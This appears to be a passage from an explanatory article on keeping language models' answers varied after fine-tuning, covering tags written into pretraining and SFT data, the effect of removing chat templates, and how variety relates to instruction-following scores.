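In pretraining, the developer puts short tags written by a language model before each passage, naming things such as its topic, location and characters. In SFT, similar tags stand between the prompt and the answer, but the developer leaves almost all of them out of the loss, so SFT doesn't train the model to copy the examples' tags. When the finished model gets a request, it writes tags and then an answer that matches them. In one example, it chose Baghdad as the location and then wrote a story about a young woman called Amira. The software can hide the tags from the user.

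To test the method, the researchers pretrained models of three sizes from scratch and fine-tuned them on Tülu 3's examples. They asked the models for stories beginning "Once upon a time", and a language model labelled each story on eight attributes, such as genre, location and the main character's name. The table gives the average entropy of the labels, which is higher when the stories are more varied.

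| Parameters | Base model | Ordinary SFT | Annotation-anchored | Share of the loss avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 8.24 | 6.86 | 7.87 | 73% |
| 1 billion | 8.47 | 6.64 | 7.67 | 56% |
| 2.5 billion | 8.56 | 6.88 | 8.30 | 85% |

With this method, the largest model averaged 62.3% on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 62.4% after ordinary SFT. The method therefore seems to preserve variety without making the model less capable, at least at this size.

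Its main drawback is that the tags have to be in the data from pretraining onward, whereas Spectrum Tuning works on an existing base model. When the 1-billion-parameter model had tags only in SFT, its entropy was 7.06, much closer to the result of ordinary SFT. Tagging the pretraining data took about three days on a machine with eight graphics processors, longer than the two days needed to pretrain the largest model, though developers could reuse the tags for bigger models.

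A developer might also write a tag by hand to request a particular setting or tone. The experiments measured variety and quality, so they don't show how well that would work.

### Removing the chat template

Example answers also share the markers of the chat template, which may be enough to bring out the assistant's usual manner. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) measured the markers' effect by giving five tuned models the same requests with and without the template, keeping the models' weights the same.

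Removing the template increased variety in 41 of 45 combinations of model and task. For one set of story completions, the average distance between Llama 3 8B's answers doubled from 0.192 to 0.385. In another test, the researchers made 1,024 requests for a random news item. The headlines were overwhelmingly about science with the template, but covered subjects such as sport, health and politics without it.

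Yun and colleagues also tried replacing the special markers with meaningless ones in the same layout, and then with just the words "user" and "assistant". In both cases, the answers still varied less than they did for the bare request, so anything that looks like a chat may bring out the assistant's habits.

Some of the extra variety is probably unwelcome. Without its template, a tuned model may act more like a base model and stray from the request, which would also raise its variety scores. Quality did suffer on a set of 805 general questions, where answers written with the template consistently did better when a reward model picked the best of several. The researchers didn't measure variety among good answers alone.

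A second experiment gives better evidence that the format matters in training. Yun and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on Tülu 3's examples with the chat template, and again without it. The version trained and tested without the template gave more varied answers on eight of nine tasks, although some of the differences were small. Both versions learned from the same example answers, so the difference can't come from the content of the examples.

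### Variety and following instructions

Two of these studies also measured instruction following with IFEval, which tests requests that a program can check, such as length limits. In Olmo 3, the share of answers that met every requirement rose from 45% for the base model to 79% at the end of the reasoning line and 82% at the end of the instruct line. The variety of answers fell by about two-thirds over the same training. A model with less varied answers can therefore be better at following instructions, at least those about checkable features rather than tone or opinion.

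It seems a model can get better at following instructions without losing much variety. One Olmo 3 RL-Zero model, trained with rewards for following checkable instructions, scored 60% and kept an average of 99% of the base model's variety.

Llama 3.2 3B, fine-tuned with a chat template, scored 31% on IFEval when the prompt used the template and 16% when it didn't. A user who removes the template to get more varied answers may therefore lose much of the model's ability to follow instructions. But a version trained without a template also scored 31%, so performance depended on using the same format in training and in use. The scores are low and the model is small, so the comparison is better evidence about the effect of format than about what current assistants can do.

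Yun and colleagues also kept the template and told a small Llama model to be creative. On eight of nine tasks, this increased variety less than removing the template did. With writing prompts, the instruction raised the variety score from 0.329 to 0.343, while removing the template raised it to 0.477. For book recommendations, the instruction reduced the entropy of the titles from 2.15 to 0.95.

This may not be a steerability failure, although it looks like one. The model wrote each answer without seeing the others, so it may have responded to every request with the same idea of a creative book.
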